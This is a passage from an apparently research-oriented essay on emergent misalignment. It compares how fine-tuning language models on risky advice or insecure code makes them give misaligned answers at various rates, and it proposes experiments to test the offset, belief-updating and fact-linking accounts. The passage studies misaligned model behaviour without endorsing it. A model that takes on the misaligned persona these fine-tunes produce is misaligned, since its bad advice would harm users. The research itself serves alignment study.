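Differences between models of similar size can be much greater. *Activation Oracles* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B separately on each of three datasets from *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025): risky financial advice, extreme sports and bad medical advice. Half of each training set was ordinary chat. Of the six resulting models, only Qwen3-8B trained on financial advice became clearly misaligned, with a misalignment rate of 18% (±8 points).

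The researchers conclude that the chat data suppressed misalignment. That may explain why five of the six models had rates close to zero, but it can't explain why Qwen3-8B was more susceptible to the financial advice, because all six had the same share of chat data. The difference was not due to a larger number of parameters either.

The results are different for models fine-tuned on insecure code. Qwen2.5-32B, trained with LoRA, gave misaligned answers 3.4% of the time, whereas GPT-4o reached 20% and GPT-4.1 about 50% on selected questions. This is not a clean comparison, because the questions and training methods differed and OpenAI has not published the sizes of its models.

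The belief-updating account may explain the difference between code and medicine. A model that can't detect a security flaw gets no evidence that the code's author is malicious, and a more capable model is more likely to detect the flaw. Dangerous medical advice may be easy for both a 7B model and a 32B model to recognize. To test this, researchers could measure how often each model detects the flaws, then check whether that rate predicts misalignment better than parameter count does.

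The subject of the bad advice seems to matter little. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports training GPT-4o on incorrect advice in eight areas, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. All eight datasets caused similar amounts of misalignment, and all caused more than insecure code did. The researchers attribute this to using the same method to generate the advice in every area, not to anything special about code.

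In those experiments, subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. The belief-updating account could explain this on the grounds that an adviser who hides mistakes is more likely to be malicious than one who makes them openly. But it could have explained the opposite result just as easily, as it did for *Knowingly Wrong*, where more extreme errors caused more misalignment. Neither result is a strong test of the account unless the likelihoods are measured in advance.

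There is also evidence that models trained on different subjects end up preferring similar answers. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) studied models fine-tuned on medical, financial and sports data, which gave misaligned answers to 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the test prompts outside their training subjects. The study then used 50 pairs of misaligned and aligned responses, curated from the medical model's outputs, to measure how much fine-tuning had shifted each model's preference towards the misaligned response. The medical and financial models shifted that way on all 50 pairs, and the sports model did on 49.

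The financial model's average shift was slightly larger than the medical model's (0.470 compared with 0.448), even though the responses came from the medical model. This supports the prediction of both the offset and belief-updating accounts that different kinds of bad advice lead to something shared. What they share need not be a single direction, since Drake and Eberstadt found low cosine similarities between the persona directions for different datasets.

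### How suddenly models change

If training works like belief updating, misalignment should stay rare for a while and then rise quickly. Zhang and colleagues compared the final training loss of many runs with how misaligned the models were. In most cases, misalignment rose gradually as the loss fell, roughly in line with the logarithm of the loss. This comparison would probably hide a sudden change, so it is weak evidence against one.

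To see why, suppose that a malicious persona gives a training answer probability pₘ and a well-meaning one gives it probability p₉. If w is the probability of the malicious persona, the loss on this answer is

L = −log[w·pₘ + (1 − w)·p₉],

which we can rearrange as

w = (e^(−L) − p₉)/(pₘ − p₉).

With pₘ = 0.3 and p₉ = 0.1, the loss is 2.30 when w is 0%, 1.61 when w is 50%, and 1.20 when w is 100%. These points lie on a smooth curve even if w jumps from 1% to 90% in a single training step, because the loss jumps with it. So misalignment can vary gradually with loss and still change suddenly over time.

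Testing the same model every few steps and plotting misalignment against the number of examples seen would be more informative. A sudden rise would still not establish that the model had updated a belief, just as the S-shaped curves for prompts do not.

### From sports teams to politics

The belief-updating account would be more convincing if it could predict which way an unrelated opinion will move. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, published in January 2026, Owen Terry tested such a prediction. He fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 99 examples in which the assistant names a team from the American South as its favourite, and another copy on 98 examples with teams from coastal states. Each example had the same question and a different team. Terry expected the Southern model to become more conservative and the coastal model more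 liberal.

Both models then rated nine political positions, institutions or issues from 0 to 9. The original model put more than 95% of its probability on a single number for eight of the nine questions. After fine-tuning, the ratings were much more spread out and sometimes far from the original ones, but they were mostly similar between the two models. Both rated the right to bear arms, usually a conservative position, higher than the original model did, and they also rated abortion favorably, which is usually a liberal view. They often gave 0 for support of ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, where the original model gave 5. Occasionally they gave 1 for gay marriage, where the original model almost always gave 9.

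The prediction of opposite shifts therefore failed. But a good Bayesian would have predicted only a modest difference between the models, rather than one liberal model and one conservative model. Suppose that 60% of people who support Southern teams are conservative, compared with 45% of those who support coastal teams. The first team name may be enough to identify the speaker's region, but another 98 names from the same region provide no more evidence about the speaker's politics. The probability of a conservative speaker would stay at 60% for one model and 45% for the other.

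The same two datasets are much stronger evidence that the speaker is someone with opinions rather than the usual assistant. An assistant that denies having preferences would hardly ever name a favourite team, while an ordinary fan readily would. If training mostly made the models imitate ordinary people, we would expect their political ratings to be similar and widely spread, because people disagree about politics. Terry similarly suggests that the models may simply have learned to express opinions.

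This explanation fits the results better than the original prediction did, but it was proposed after the results were known. If it is right, training on favourite soups or colours should have much the same effect, but the study had no such control. The offset account allows a similar explanation, in which both runs strengthened the same direction for stating preferences. Researchers could test this by subtracting one model's average change in activations from the other's to remove the shared part, then checking whether the remainder shifts political answers in opposite directions.

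Terry's other explanation is that fine-tuning damaged the models. When asked to explain their more extreme ratings, the models sometimes defended them, but also contradicted them or wrote nonsense. One justification for the highest rating on abortion was "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection". In one case, the Southern model was asked about a rating of 1 for gay marriage and replied that it should have given 9. The coastal model was less coherent overall. If the ratings are mostly noise, there is little in them for any of the accounts to explain.

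The datasets may also have been too similar. Florida and South Carolina are both Southern and coastal, and the paper doesn't say whether their teams appeared in both sets. None of the nine questions asked where the speaker was from. This matters a lot for the fact-linking account, in which the model links a team to a region and the region to politics, because the political questions mention neither a team nor a region. The models may never have inferred a region, or they may have inferred one and drawn no political conclusion from it.

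### Inferring a concept the model has never met

All the tasks so far rely on familiar concepts. Berglund and colleagues point out that GPT-3 already knew how to answer in German, and suggest that tasks with no examples in pretraining would be a tougher test. Even a less familiar concept can cause errors. In early trials of Locations, Treutlein and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 identified Ankara as Istanbul, even when the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities. The model could distinguish London from Paris, which are also about 350 km apart, so the problem was probably Istanbul's greater fame and not a lack of precision.

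A strong prior only partly explains why GPT-3.5 settled on Istanbul. The main experiment added at most 200 km of noise to each distance, so a careful reasoner could rule out Istanbul, however famous it is, from a few distances to well-placed cities. GPT-3.5's knowledge of geography is less exact, which would weaken the evidence. Gradient descent may also have settled on Istanbul early because it already gave nearly correct distances.

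To test a concept that a model lacks, researchers could invent a trait, such as "velmic", for people who choose blue things in summer and round things in winter. A model has learned about colours, shapes and seasons, but nothing in its training would lead it to connect them in this way or to associate the combination with anything else.

The researchers would first train some copies of a model on documents about velmic people, including two of their other habits, such as collecting maps and sleeping badly. They would then train every copy only on choices between objects, with no mention of the word "velmic" or the habits. Finally, they would ask each copy to describe its own tastes and say whether it collects maps.

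| Documents in the first stage | Offset | Belief updating | Fact linking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Learns the choices but can't describe the trait | The same | The same |
| Many more velmic people | Little further effect once the concept is clear | Needs fewer choices in the second stage | Stronger link to the other habits |
| Other habits first, choices afterwards | Little effect | Little effect | Other habits rarely follow |

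The order of the training documents gives the clearest test of the fact-linking account. Feng and colleagues' models were much better at drawing conclusions from new facts when they had been trained on the original facts before the implications. The other two accounts give no particular reason for order to matter, as long as the model ends up with the same concept.

The researchers would take two measurements between the stages to separate the offset and belief-updating accounts. They would use a linear classifier to measure how clearly the activations represent the trait. They would also tell the model that it is velmic and measure how much better it then predicts the choices, which would show how strongly the choices count as evidence for the trait. Among copies that match on both measurements, the belief-updating account predicts that those that had read about more velmic people would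 need fewer choices, because being velmic would have a higher prior. The offset account predicts little difference.

If a model with no preparation could describe itself as preferring blue things in summer and round things in winter, that would be a problem for the strict offset account. Its defenders could reply that the model already represents anything it can describe, as GPT-3.5 must in some sense represent x + 883. But "existing concept" would then include every combination of familiar ideas, so the prediction that training can't go beyond existing concepts would rule out very little.

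### Inferring many unrelated facts at once

*Connecting the Dots* trained models on several hidden values together, but all the values in each run were of the same kind, such as cities or functions.

A stronger test would mix cities, functions, coins and people in one dataset and increase the number of hidden facts from one to a thousand, while keeping the number of examples per fact the same. One version would use code names, and in another the hidden facts would be unnamed traits of the model itself, such as a preference for risk, short words or early trains.

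The offset account makes a fairly precise prediction for the unnamed traits, because one constant vector can be the sum of many. Suppose there are K traits whose vectors have the same length and point in random directions in a space of d dimensions. Along any one trait's direction, the other K − 1 vectors typically contribute interference of

√((K − 1)/d)

relative to the trait's own strength. With d = 5,120, this is only 0.06 for 20 traits and 0.31 for 500. The length of the sum grows as √K, however, so with 100 traits it would be ten times as long as a single vector. Strong steering tends to make models incoherent, so the model would probably break down long before the traits became impossible to tell apart. With code names, a constant vector would fail much sooner, for the same reason that it can't represent 19 functions at once.

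On the belief-updating account, accuracy on unrelated named facts should stay about the same as their number grows, because a Bayesian would not treat evidence about a coin as evidence about a city. Traits of one speaker, however, can be related. If few people both love gambling and read every contract, evidence for one trait should weaken belief in the other, even when there are only two traits to learn.

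The fact-linking account also predicts stable accuracy for named facts until the model runs out of room to store them. But it predicts that the model will make false connections when the data contain a coincidental pattern. If most of the European cities had code names ending in 7, for example, the model might place a new city whose name ends in 7 in Europe.

The models' mistakes would therefore be as informative as their scores. Answers that blend several hidden facts would support the offset account, and answers that shift towards what was most likely before training would support belief updating. Answers that are correct for other names with a shared attribute would support fact linking. The failure on x + 5 would be an easy place to start. If GPT-3.5's successors can define the function when they learn it alone but not when they learn it with 18 others, interference is the likely cause,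 and the wrong answers may show its source.
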